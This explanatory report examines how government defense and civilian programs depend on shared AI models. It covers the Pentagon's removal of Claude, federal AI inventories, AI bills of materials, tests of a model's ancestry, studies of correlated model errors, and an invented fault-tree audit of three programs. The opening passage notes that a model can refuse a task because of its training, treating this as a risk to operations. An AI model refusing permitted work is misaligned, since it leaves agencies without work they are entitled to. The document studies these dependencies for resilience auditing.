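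For a dependency map, a remote shutoff and a refusal by the model are separate failures. A company needs access to a model to switch it off remotely, and Anthropic did not have that access on the department's systems. A model can refuse a task because of its training without any outside signal, so a copy on an isolated network could also refuse. The department tested each new version of Claude before using it, which could catch many such refusals but probably not all.

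On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Reuters mentions no government appeal against Lin's decision.

### How much the department had removed

Lin's ruling did not stop the removal. Two weeks later, on September 10, Under Secretary of Defense Emil Michael estimated that the move to other models was "about 90%" complete and expected to finish by the end of the month. The work on Maven, a Palantir system for analyzing intelligence and identifying targets, had moved months earlier, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

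Michael didn't say whether the 90% was a share of systems, users, the amount of work or something else. Vincent's report concerns classified systems, not everything contractors ran. The figure could also include only the uses the department knew about. If the search had missed one use in five, moving 90% of the known uses would mean moving 72% of all uses.

There seem to be no public figures for the number of systems affected, the exemptions granted or the cost to the department. Anthropic has said that the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but that figure doesn't measure how well the search worked. An outsider would need the contractors' reports to judge that, along with an independent check on them, such as network records showing which applications had contacted Claude.

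Even those records would miss some use. One US official told Vincent that they paid for Claude themselves and could do in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. If any of that was official work, an inventory of government systems wouldn't show that Claude was used for it.

The classified networks were probably the easiest place to search, because Claude was the only AI model running on them in February. Any program there that used an AI model then was using Claude. Michael said relying on a single model was a mistake regardless of the dispute, and Maven's users now have versions of ChatGPT and Grok.

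Having several models gives the department alternatives if it loses one. It also makes the next search harder, because knowing that a program uses AI is no longer enough to know which model it uses. If the department had to remove Grok next year, it would need a record of which programs had switched to it and when.

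## Inventories and bills of materials for AI systems

The Pentagon had to search for Claude because it had no complete record of which model each program ran. US civilian agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, and some software suppliers provide bills of materials for their products. Both kinds of document could help supply such a record.

### What US agencies publish

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) decides what goes into the inventories. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) gave agencies until December 22, 2025, to submit their latest entries and until January 28, 2026, to post public versions. Agencies have to include AI that contractors supply and AI embedded in other software.

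The combined US federal inventory lists 3,611 AI uses at 56 agencies, including 1,818 in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The total is 69% higher than the revised 2024 count of 2,133 reported by FedScoop, and 105% higher than the 1,757 first published for that year. The Department of Health and Human Services reported the most uses, 447, according to CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026).

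OMB designed the inventory to show what agencies do with AI, so it has few of the fields that an audit of independence needs:

| What an auditor would ask | What OMB collects |
|---|---|
| Who supplied the system? | The vendor's name, as free text |
| Which model and version does it run? | No field |
| What data trained it? | A free-text description |
| Who hosts it, and in which cloud region? | No field |
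| What happens if it fails? | Whether it has an appropriate fail-safe, for deployed high-impact uses only |

If Palantir supplied a system that ran on Claude, an agency could correctly enter "Palantir" in the vendor field. It could mention the model in one of its free-text answers, but nothing requires it to. Vendor names are also harder to match than the codes in the European register, because one agency might enter a company's full name and another an abbreviation.

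The exemptions cover many of the defenses that matter most. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to file, and other agencies leave out AI in national security systems. OMB also lets agencies report 20 common uses of commercial AI in bulk, unless a use is high-impact. One of the 20 is managing or implementing security controls for information systems, including cybersecurity.

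These rules would treat the three imaginary agencies differently. The cybersecurity agency might report its alert sorter in a single line covering all its commercial security tools. The health agency would probably list its outbreak detector separately and name the contractor. If a state ran the election office, its AI systems wouldn't appear in a federal inventory.

Real entries have similar gaps. The FBI's 2023 inventory included Amazon Rekognition, an image-analysis service. Because the entry gave both the product and its supplier, a reader could look for other agencies that used the same service. But the entry was missing from the Justice Department's 2024 inventory, according to FedScoop, and a reader can't tell from that alone whether the FBI had stopped using the service. OMB now requires agencies to list a discontinued use for one more year, which should make such omissions easier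 to interpret. Even so, the department says its 2025 inventory of 315 entries is incomplete because it withheld some information, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*.

The Department of Energy, which helps protect the power grid from cyberattacks, gives estimated license counts for the bulk categories in its *DOE AI Use Case Inventory*. The counts suggest how many employees would notice an outage, but they don't show whether those employees use the same model as another department.

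Tracking entries over time is also difficult. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* notes that agencies report on themselves, that some offices are unsure what to include, and that some entries lack unique identifiers. OMB could fix the biggest omission by adding fields for the model, its version and its host, but many agencies would have to ask their contractors for this information.

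### How a software list works

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a product's components, the components within those, and so on. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which CISA issued in July with agencies from more than a dozen other countries, sets out what each entry should contain. The main items are the component's name, version, producer and license, an identifier that computers can look up, and the other components it needs.

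Each entry should also have a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Two identical files have the same hash even if their names differ, and almost any change to a file's contents produces a different hash.

Organizations mostly use these lists to respond to security flaws. If researchers find a flaw in a widely used piece of code, a company can search its lists for that code instead of asking every supplier. An auditor could also compare the lists from several defense programs to find components they share.

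These lists should distinguish unknown information from withheld information so that an auditor can tell how to get what is missing. A contractor that is withholding the name of its base model might disclose it under a confidentiality agreement, but one that doesn't know the name has to ask its own supplier.

### What the AI versions add

CISA's July guidance adds no fields for AI. It refers readers instead to guidelines that the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), in which CISA takes part, published in May. Those guidelines are voluntary and group their fields into seven clusters: the list itself, the whole system, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The most useful fields for finding shared dependencies are these:

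| Field | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Model name, version and identifier | Two programs that run the same model |
| Model producer | The companies that trained or fine-tuned the model |
| Model hash | Identical copies under different names |
| Model description | The earlier model from which a developer made this one |
| Dataset provenance | Training data that two models have in common |
| System data flow | Outside services to which the product sends text |

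The model producer field can hold several names, whereas CISA's guidance for ordinary software allows only one producer per component. A company that fine-tunes another developer's model can therefore list both itself and that developer.

The guidelines treat a model's ancestry less clearly. They give it as one example of what to include in the model description, alongside abilities and limitations, and prose descriptions may be hard to match automatically. A separate field for relationships between components can record that one derives from another, which would be easier to search. Coverage of hosting is also incomplete, because the infrastructure cluster covers supporting software and links to a hardware list but has no field specifically for the hosting company or cloud region.

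Suppliers usually write these lists in one of two formats, CycloneDX or SPDX. Both could describe AI models by April 2024, according to VentureBeat's *Seven steps to AI supply chain visibility*. They organize the information differently:

| | CycloneDX | SPDX 3.0 AI profile |
|---|---|---|
| The model | A component with a model card attached | An AI package with its own set of fields |
| Training data | Datasets named in the model card | A "trained on" link to a dataset's entry |
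| Ancestry | A list of ancestors in the component's pedigree | A "descendant of" link to another model's entry |

SPDX's links are closer to the arrows on a dependency map, but either format can show that systems share a base model. The choice of format matters less than whether suppliers record a model's ancestry, which both formats make optional.

### One base model under two product names

Here are simplified records for two invented products, one sold to a cybersecurity agency and the other to a health agency:

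| Field | Cyber program | Health program |
|---|---|---|
| Product | AlertSort 4.2 | WardWatch 1.7 |
| Model | AlertSort-LM 2 | ClinText 3 |
| Model hash | 71c0… | e84b… |
| Derived from | Basis-70B | MedBase 1 |
| MedBase 1 derived from | | Basis-70B |
| Basis-70B hash | 9f3a… | 9f3a… |
| Data used for fine-tuning | Intrusion alerts | Hospital reports |
| Host | A commercial cloud | The agency's own servers |

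The products, models and hosts all differ. So do the hashes of the finished models, because fine-tuning changes the file. The auditor finds the connection only by tracing each model back to Basis-70B, where the hashes match.

An outage at the commercial cloud would stop only the cyber program. But both models could have inherited the same flaw from Basis-70B, and a problem with its license could affect both agencies.

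If the health contractor's record had stopped at MedBase 1, the two records would have had nothing in common. A contractor might also leave out the base model because its developer forbids customers to name it, or because the contractor wants buyers to think it built the model itself.

### Missing and outdated records

Few organizations have fully adopted even ordinary software bills of materials (SBOMs). *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, surveyed 334 organizations in late 2025. Only 9% had a mature, automated system, another 25% used SBOMs broadly, and 44% were piloting them or making limited use of them. Adoption among organizations generally is probably lower, because most respondents were large organizations and more than 80% were companies directly affected by a coming EU requirement.

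The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to keep a bill of materials for each digital product and show it to regulators on request. This requirement becomes fully applicable in December 2027. But the list has to cover only the product's top-level dependencies, so it could leave out a base model several steps down.

Records for AI models have less of the information that matters. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automatic generator to produce bills of materials for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, a public site where developers share models. Each model had more than 100 downloads. Every resulting bill had all the required fields, but these cover little more than the basic structure. Fields specific to AI, such as limitations and safety risks, were often weak or empty. A generator can't include information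 that a developer never wrote down. Public models should also be easier to document than a contractor's private one.

A customer who can't download a hosted model can't calculate its hash, and the provider can replace the model without changing anything on the customer's computers. CISA acknowledges that cloud software changes so often that a new list for every change could overwhelm both supplier and customer.

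Gateways make this worse. They offer many companies' models through one connection, and the model that answers may not be the one the customer requested. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites documented cases of gateways switching customers to a different or weaker model without telling them.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 connections from three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. One model scored about 84% on medical questions when accessed through its developer but only about 37% through the resellers. A health agency probably wouldn't knowingly buy from such a reseller, but one of its contractors' suppliers might. A reseller that passes the check could also switch to a different model the next month.

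Auditors can test for partial substitution cheaply in some cases. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a method that looks for replies the claimed model would be unlikely to write. An audit takes 200 requests and a few minutes of computing, and costs less than 16 cents in fees. On 26 connections that served the claimed model, the method raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. When another model answered 10% of the requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But the auditor has to score the replies with a local copy of the claimed model, so an outsider couldn't use the method to check a closed model such as Claude.

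### Testing a model's ancestry

Provenance testing compares the behavior of two models to check whether one descends from the other. Fine-tuning usually leaves much of a model's behavior intact, so a descendant's outputs should match its ancestor's more often than they match those of unrelated models.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a statistical test. To check whether ClinText descends from Basis-70B, an auditor would:

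1. Give both models the same random snippets of text, avoiding any with an obvious continuation.
2. Record how often they produce the same next token, which is a word or part of one.
3. Repeat the comparison between ClinText and several control models that are not its ancestors.
4. Check whether ClinText agrees with Basis-70B significantly more than with every control.

Let *μ* be the rate of agreement with Basis-70B, *μᵢ* the rate with control model *i*, *m* the average of the two, and *T* the number of snippets. The test statistic is:

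*z* = (*μ* − *μᵢ*) / √(2*m*(1 − *m*) / *T*)

Suppose ClinText matches Basis-70B on 520 of 1,000 snippets and the closest control on 400. Then *z* is about 5.4, and chance would produce a gap that large less than once in ten million tries. If ClinText matched Basis-70B on only 410, *z* would be about 0.5, and the gap could easily be luck. The test sets a stricter threshold when there are more controls, since each extra comparison makes a fluke more likely.

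Nikolić and colleagues tried the method on more than 600 public models. With 3,000 snippets per model, the method found 80–90% of the true relationships, and 90–95% of the ancestors it identified were correct. More snippets revealed more relationships but also produced more false matches, because the test began to pick up faint similarities between unrelated models.

Precision, the share of identified ancestors that were correct, depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four random controls, it fell to 55% on one set of models and below 10% on a more varied set. Two medical models might resemble each other only because both learned medical language, so an auditor testing a health program needs medical controls.

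The method's accuracy also depends on how the auditor formats requests. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) retested the 2025 method on 770 pairs of models. It measured accuracy as the chance that a related pair scores higher than an unrelated one, so guessing would give 0.5. The method scored 0.988 when every model received plain text, but only 0.556 when chat models received their usual chat formatting. Many contractors' products use chat formatting, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to an audit.

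Stemma tests whether one model descends from another using 40 multiple-choice questions. It selects questions that the suspected ancestor answers wrongly but confidently, giving the same answer when the options are reordered. It also favors wrong answers that an unrelated model rarely gives. Shared unusual mistakes are better evidence of ancestry than shared correct answers, which many models give.

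Stemma scored 0.967 on the same 770 pairs. At a threshold that would falsely flag 1% of unrelated pairs, it detected 87.8% of the related ones. It still worked after changes such as adding a system prompt or letting the model look up documents. A check takes under a minute once the questions are ready.

Even with a 1% false alarm rate, many of the matches in a large audit could be wrong. Suppose a government compares 1,000 pairs of models, of which 20 are related. Stemma would find about 18 of those but also flag about 10 unrelated pairs, so more than a third of its matches would be wrong. Zhang, Safronov and Martin advise against using its results as the only evidence.

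The tests also have practical limits. Stemma needs the suspected ancestor's internal scores for each possible answer, so testing for descent from a closed model may require its developer's help. The 2025 method needs only the models' replies, but a defense product may return only "suspicious" or "harmless". Neither study tested models larger than 14 billion parameters, and neither method is designed to catch a supplier that deliberately disguises a model's origin.

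If a contractor lets the auditor read the model file, the auditor can compare its weights with those of other models without asking any questions. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) presents one such method, though it works only with a common model design and needs more study on larger and merged models.

A government could write these checks into its contracts by requiring each contractor to declare its model's ancestry and give auditors direct access to the model. An auditor would then compare the model with its declared ancestor and with the base models that other programs use. If ClinText's contractor declared only MedBase 1 but the comparison suggested descent from Basis-70B, the auditor could ask the contractor about Basis-70B.

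## Measuring whether different AI models make the same mistakes

Ancestry tests can show that two products descend from one base model. But products built on models that different companies trained separately could still fail on the same cases, as separately written programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. An auditor has to compare the models' mistakes to find out whether this happens.

This concern grew out of research on algorithmic monoculture, the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can lower the overall quality of decisions even when the shared algorithm is more accurate case by case. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) extended this research to separate systems that share components.

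### Two models that are each wrong 10% of the time

Suppose models A and B come from different companies, judge the same cases and are each wrong on 10% of them. Their errors could overlap a little or completely:

| | Independent errors | Half of errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 85% | 90% |
| Only A wrong | 9% | 5% | 0% |
| Only B wrong | 9% | 5% | 0% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 5% | 10% |
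| Share of A's errors that B catches | 90% | 50% | 0% |

If both are wrong on 5% of cases, B catches only half of A's errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that links the overlap to the models' error rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors, *ρ*:

both wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

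Independent errors have a correlation of zero. For the half-shared pair, 0.05 = 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*, so *ρ* is about 0.44.

Choosing the pair of models with the lowest error correlation can backfire. Two models that are each wrong on 20% of cases, and whose errors have a correlation of 0.2, are both wrong on the same 7.2% of cases. Their errors are less correlated than those of A and B, but they fail together more often.

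Counting how often two models agree can also mislead, because accurate models agree often just by being right. Two independent models with 99% accuracy are both right or both wrong on 98% of cases. The half-shared pair manages only 90%, so raw agreement would make the independent pair look more alike. A fair comparison has to hold accuracy fixed, either by comparing pairs with similar error rates or by subtracting the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

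similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For A and B, the expected agreement is 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. If they share half their errors, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44. The independent pair with 99% accuracy scores zero.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined this measure for multiple-choice questions. The refined version, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability each model gives to each option, so that a 51–49 split and a 49–51 split don't count as complete disagreement. These refinements matter less for a program that only labels items "suspicious" or "harmless", because each item has only one possible wrong label.

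### How often models give the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 349 models that answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a HuggingFace leaderboard, this happened 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Among 71 models that answered 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, it happened 60% of the time, compared with about 33% for random choices.

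Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well the resume fit the job description in 1,800 pairings. The models' errors, measured against human ratings of some of those pairings, were again correlated.

Two models from the same company were predicted to agree slightly more often, by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm. A shared architecture predicted 7.6 points more agreement on HuggingFace, where that information was available. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than a shared company, with an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy predicting about 5.5 points more agreement. Two highly accurate models from competing companies may therefore share more of their wrong answers than two mediocre models from the same company.

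In the Helm data, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. A supplier register would list them under separate companies, so an auditor who saw such a result should ask both companies what their models were built from.

Goel and colleagues found a similar trend after correcting for accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of the trend.

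Kim and colleagues calculated these agreement rates only from questions that both models got wrong, so the rates don't show how often both models fail on the same question. Two models could give identical wrong answers every time they both failed, yet rarely fail together.

Models can also easily agree more often than random guessing would predict when one wrong option is especially tempting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because that option was tempting.

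### Larger groups and newer models

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. Each of the 1,000 pairs had labels from 100 people. If *k* is the number of models and *φ* the average correlation between their errors, the formula is:

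effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The models were wrong about a third of the time, partly because the test included many pairs that people disagree about, so their errors might overlap less in a defense program with clearer cases.

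Averages over pairs can still hide how often three or more programs fail together. Suppose each of three programs is wrong on 10% of cases, and every pair is wrong together on 5%. All three might never fail together, or they might do so on 5% of cases, so the auditor has to count triple failures directly.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) covered 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 math problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

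Using models from different families may not do much to prevent shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly available models judge true and false claims, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the verdicts it rose slightly. That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so knowing which two models a country uses is much more informative than knowing they come from different families.

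*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) also found that the small models it tested tended to err on the same estimation problems, and that models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families.

### Where models differ

Models have different weaknesses, and the amount of overlap depends on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting, found a correlation of 0.74 between the errors of Claude and Gemini. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which used 62 other tasks, found a correlation of only 0.12 between the two, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. The studies measured errors differently, so the gap between 0.74 and 0.12 isn't exact, but an auditor can't assume that a correlation from one kind of work holds for another.

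A carefully chosen mixture of models can also outperform an ordinary one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) estimated the diversity of 38 models by compressing their replies to open-ended prompts. If two replies take up much less space when compressed together than separately, they have a similar structure. The paper corrected for the replies' length and the characters they contained.

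Pairs of models that were more diverse by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, though the association was modest. When groups of five models voted, those chosen for diversity gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for groups whose members were just as accurate individually.

Majority voting doesn't always make good use of that diversity. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

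*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out, in favor of sharing, that a shared system can combine several models and then match or beat separate systems. Three agencies might well make fewer mistakes with one excellent combined service than with three mediocre ones. But an outage would cut off all three at once, so the argument applies more to wrong answers than to access.

### Malware, DNA orders and fake images

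Antivirus companies have dealt with a similar problem for years, because some products license another company's detection engine, some share an owner, and some copy other products' results. *ClarAVy* (2025) describes a tool that combines the verdicts of many antivirus products and counts related products as one vote when they agree.

Using different types of features can make malware classifiers somewhat more diverse. In *Image-Based Techniques and Ensemble Soft Voting for Malware Classification* (2026), 15 classifiers sorted malicious programs into 17 families. Pairs of classifiers disagreed on about 17% of samples when they used the same type of feature and about 22% when they used different types.

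*Malformer* (Howard, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) combined text, image, graph and audio representations of each program in a single detector. It was 98.3% accurate, at least 4.6 percentage points better than the comparison detectors, which used only one or two representations. This gain in accuracy doesn't show how often separate detectors would fail together.

General-purpose language models rarely raised the same false alarms in a test on security logs. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave the logs to five models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Of the false alarms, 350 came from only one or two models each, while 19 came from four or more. In 18 of those 19, many of the models relied on suspicious-sounding names, such as a scheduled task called "clear_logs".

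Anand and colleagues didn't compare the attacks that the models missed, because a model that misses an attack often produces nothing to compare. Missed attacks matter more for independence than false alarms do, since a false alarm wastes an analyst's time but doesn't let an attacker through.

Biological screening has a better test. Companies that make DNA to order use screening tools to catch requests for dangerous sequences. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prepared 999 sequences and compared the results of six tools. All six agreed with NIST on 923 sequences, only one tool disagreed on 72, and two disagreed on the other four, so a majority vote matched NIST on every sequence.

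That is encouraging, but NIST had tried to choose clear-cut cases, and the tools were specialized software, not language models. One tool also became more accurate after its developer aligned its database with those of the other tools. Such cooperation is useful, but it could leave every tool with the same gap.

*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026) found only modest overlap in the mistakes made by detectors of AI-made images. Three open detectors all missed the same 86 of 2,000 AI-made images, compared with about 58 expected from their individual miss rates if their mistakes were independent. In a smaller test of five detection methods, requiring two to agree cut false alarms from 28% of real photographs to 2%, but it also reduced the share of AI images caught from 98% to 91.5%. Ali found no earlier research on whether these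 detectors judge images independently.

The biggest gap in the research is on the tasks the three imaginary agencies do. There seems to be no published study of whether language models from different companies miss the same intrusions, outbreaks in hospital reports or networks of fake accounts.

### Failures that accuracy tests miss

Benchmark designers usually assume that every model returns an answer. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes an image-checking system where that assumption failed. The system combined five scores from three detectors. Three of the scores came from versions of one detector that all prepared images in the same way, so when an image made this step fail, none of the three returned a score.

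In one case, four of the five scores were missing and the remaining detector classified the image as real. The combined system still gave a 99.85% probability that the image was made by AI, because nobody had trained it to handle missing scores. None of the 2,080 images in the accuracy tests had naturally caused a detector to return no score. Singh and colleagues found that requiring scores from detectors of at least two different designs would have prevented the failure.

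Two defense programs could fail for the same reason even if their models made completely different mistakes. For example, if both contractors used the same software to extract text from documents, a new file format might stop both programs. Comparing the models alone would not reveal this shared dependency.

The format of a test can also hide joint failures. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without answer options, all the models tested were wrong on the same 12.7% of them, a larger share than with multiple choice. Presumably, some of the models had guessed correctly when they had options.

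### A test an auditor could run

An auditor should test the complete products where possible, and also the models behind them, so that the results show where a shared weakness comes from. The test could work like this:

1. **Build a shared set of cases.** Experts choose texts that every model can judge, such as messages that may or may not ask for a password. They include difficult cases and keep the answers from the contractors, as NIST did. The set also stays secret afterward so that developers can't train on it.
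2. **Add matching cases for each program.** A cyber program may accept only emails and a health program only hospital reports. The auditor can give both the same kind of difficulty, such as new slang, a less common language or a damaged file.
3. **Run each case several times.** AI answers vary, so one run might miss an occasional error. The auditor records the version of each product and counts missing answers separately from wrong ones.
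4. **Count failures together.** On the shared set, the auditor counts how often each model, each pair and all three fail, with missed threats separate from false alarms. For the matching cases, the comparison is between the difficulties that weaken each program.
5. **Compare the counts with independence.** The individual error rates give the number of joint failures to expect by chance.

The matching cases are needed because two programs that never process the same text can still share a weakness. Suppose each program misses 34% of cases written in a new slang and 4% of all others, and 20% of its cases contain the slang. Each then misses 10% overall. If the slang always reaches both at the same time, they fail together about 2.4% of the time, compared with 1% if their failures were independent.

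A set of 1,000 shared cases would be enough to detect a large overlap. Two models that are each wrong on 10% of cases would share about 10 errors if they erred independently, while the half-shared pair would share about 50. Proving independence is much harder. Even if three such models never failed together on 1,000 cases, the true rate of joint failure could still be as high as 0.3%, three times the rate expected under independence. An attacker may also search for inputs that defeat several models at once, and ordinary cases wouldn't represent those inputs.

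Between full tests, the auditor could use a check from Gorbett and colleagues that doesn't require knowing the right answers. Each model judges a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models accept the same contradictory pair, they share an error. The check misses cases where both models consistently choose the wrong side, so it gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors. An agency could still run it on new material every day.

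## A worked audit of three defense programs

This section uses an invented case to show how supplier registers, fault trees, screening and error tests fit together. The programs, companies and models are fictional, and the failure rates are round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple, but the programs work the way real ones do.

### The three programs

The first program, P1, sorts reports of software flaws so that engineers fix the most dangerous flaws first. Its closest real counterpart is Gold Eagle, a US clearinghouse that the White House (2026) announced in July. It collects reports of flaws from many industries and uses AI to help rank them. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains that selected reports then go to VINCE, a Carnegie Mellon University platform where the people who find flaws work with the companies that have to fix them. A senior official said Anthropic's Mythos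 would be one of the models that hunt for flaws, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

P2 screens orders for synthetic DNA, which somebody could use to build a dangerous virus. Companies that make DNA compare each ordered sequence with lists of known pathogens and toxins and send suspicious matches to human reviewers, as *CRC-Screen* (2026) describes. If an order includes a dangerous sequence, the company should also check that the customer has a legitimate use for it, according to *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*.

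AI can make the customer check much cheaper. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on gathering evidence about 41 customers. The best setup cost $1.18 per customer, including a human's review of the results, compared with $14.04 when people did the work without AI.

P3 looks for networks of fake accounts that spread the same message. *Unmasking information manipulation* (Richard, Giordani and colleagues, 2023) describes a method from VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign information campaigns. An AI model turns each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If two posts have similar numbers but are in different languages, one is probably a translation of the other. If they are in the same language, comparing their letters separates near-copies from rewordings.

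VIGINUM's researchers tried two models for the first step, a Google model that anyone can download and an OpenAI model that customers pay to use over the internet. The method is the same with either, but only the downloaded model would keep working if its developer cut off access. France's strategy for 2026–2030 strengthens the agency's role, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update 03/03/2026* (2026).

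The auditor first has to decide what counts as failure. P1 fails if a dangerous flaw stays near the bottom of the queue, and P3 fails if a network goes unnoticed until after the vote. Failure is harder to define for P2. A DNA company that holds every order during an outage won't ship anything dangerous, but it also won't supply laboratories that are racing to make a vaccine. P2 therefore fails if the company either ships something dangerous or delays those laboratories' orders for a long time.

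### Searching layer by layer

A cybersecurity agency runs P1, a health agency runs P2 and an election office runs P3. Their contractors are TriageCo, GeneCheck and NetTrace, which have different owners. An auditor who read only the contracts would report that the programs had nothing in common.

The auditor therefore asks the contractors about their own suppliers. TriageCo buys access to a model called M1. GeneCheck truthfully answers that it has no contract with an AI developer, but it sends customers' details to an outside screening service that calls M1. DNA companies can already buy this kind of service. *AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026) notes that tools such as Cliver, a screening service that other software can call, mean they don't have to build their own. NetTrace uses M2, from a different developer.

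Both developers run their models on the same cloud, C1. GeneCheck keeps its sequence database on another cloud, C2, and had told the health agency that P2 "runs on C2." That was true of the database, but P2 needs both clouds to finish an order, so an outage of either one can stop it.

| Layer | P1 | P2 | P3 | Shared by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Cybersecurity | Health | Elections | None |
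| Direct vendor | TriageCo | GeneCheck | NetTrace | None |
| Model | M1 | M1 | M2 | P1 and P2 |
| Cloud | C1 | C1 and C2 | C1 | All three |

### Drawing the fault tree

Let *a*, *b* and *c* be failures inside P1, P2 and P3 themselves, such as a corrupted database or a reviewer's mistake. The auditor found no working substitute for any model or cloud, so any one failure on a program's list is enough to stop it. With a plus sign for "or":

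P1 = *a* + M1 + C1

P2 = *b* + M1 + C1 + C2

P3 = *c* + M2 + C1

Multiplication stands for "and", so the event that all three programs fail is P1 × P2 × P3. C1 is on every list and is enough by itself. Setting it aside leaves:

(*a* + M1)(*b* + M1 + C2)(*c* + M2)

M1 stops both P1 and P2, so the first two brackets reduce to M1 + *ab* + *a*C2. Multiplying that by the last bracket and putting C1 back gives:

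all three fail = C1 + M1*c* + M1M2 + *abc* + *ab*M2 + *a*C2*c* + *a*C2M2

Each term is a minimal cut set:

| Cut set | Order | What has to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| {C1} | 1 | The shared cloud fails |
| {M1, *c*} | 2 | M1 stops P1 and P2, and P3 fails by itself |
| {M1, M2} | 2 | Both models fail |
| {*a*, *b*, *c*} | 3 | Each program fails by itself |
| {*a*, *b*, M2} | 3 | P1 and P2 fail by themselves, and M2 stops P3 |
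| {*a*, C2, *c*} | 3 | P1 and P3 fail by themselves, and C2 stops P2 |
| {*a*, C2, M2} | 3 | P1 fails by itself, C2 stops P2 and M2 stops P3 |

C1 alone can stop all three programs, whereas M1 can do so only if something else stops P3. Someone reading the supplier list might still worry most about M1, because two programs visibly depend on it.

### Screening the two models

The tree treats M1 and M2 as separate, so the auditor looks for coupling factors between them:

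| Possible link | What the auditor finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Both run on C1 | Already in the tree |
| Developer | Two unrelated companies | Drop |
| Updates | Different schedules, with a trial period before each release | Drop |
| Ancestry | A provenance test suggests that both descend from one open base model, and the developers confirm it | Keep |
| Mistakes | Both fail on many of the same test cases | Keep |

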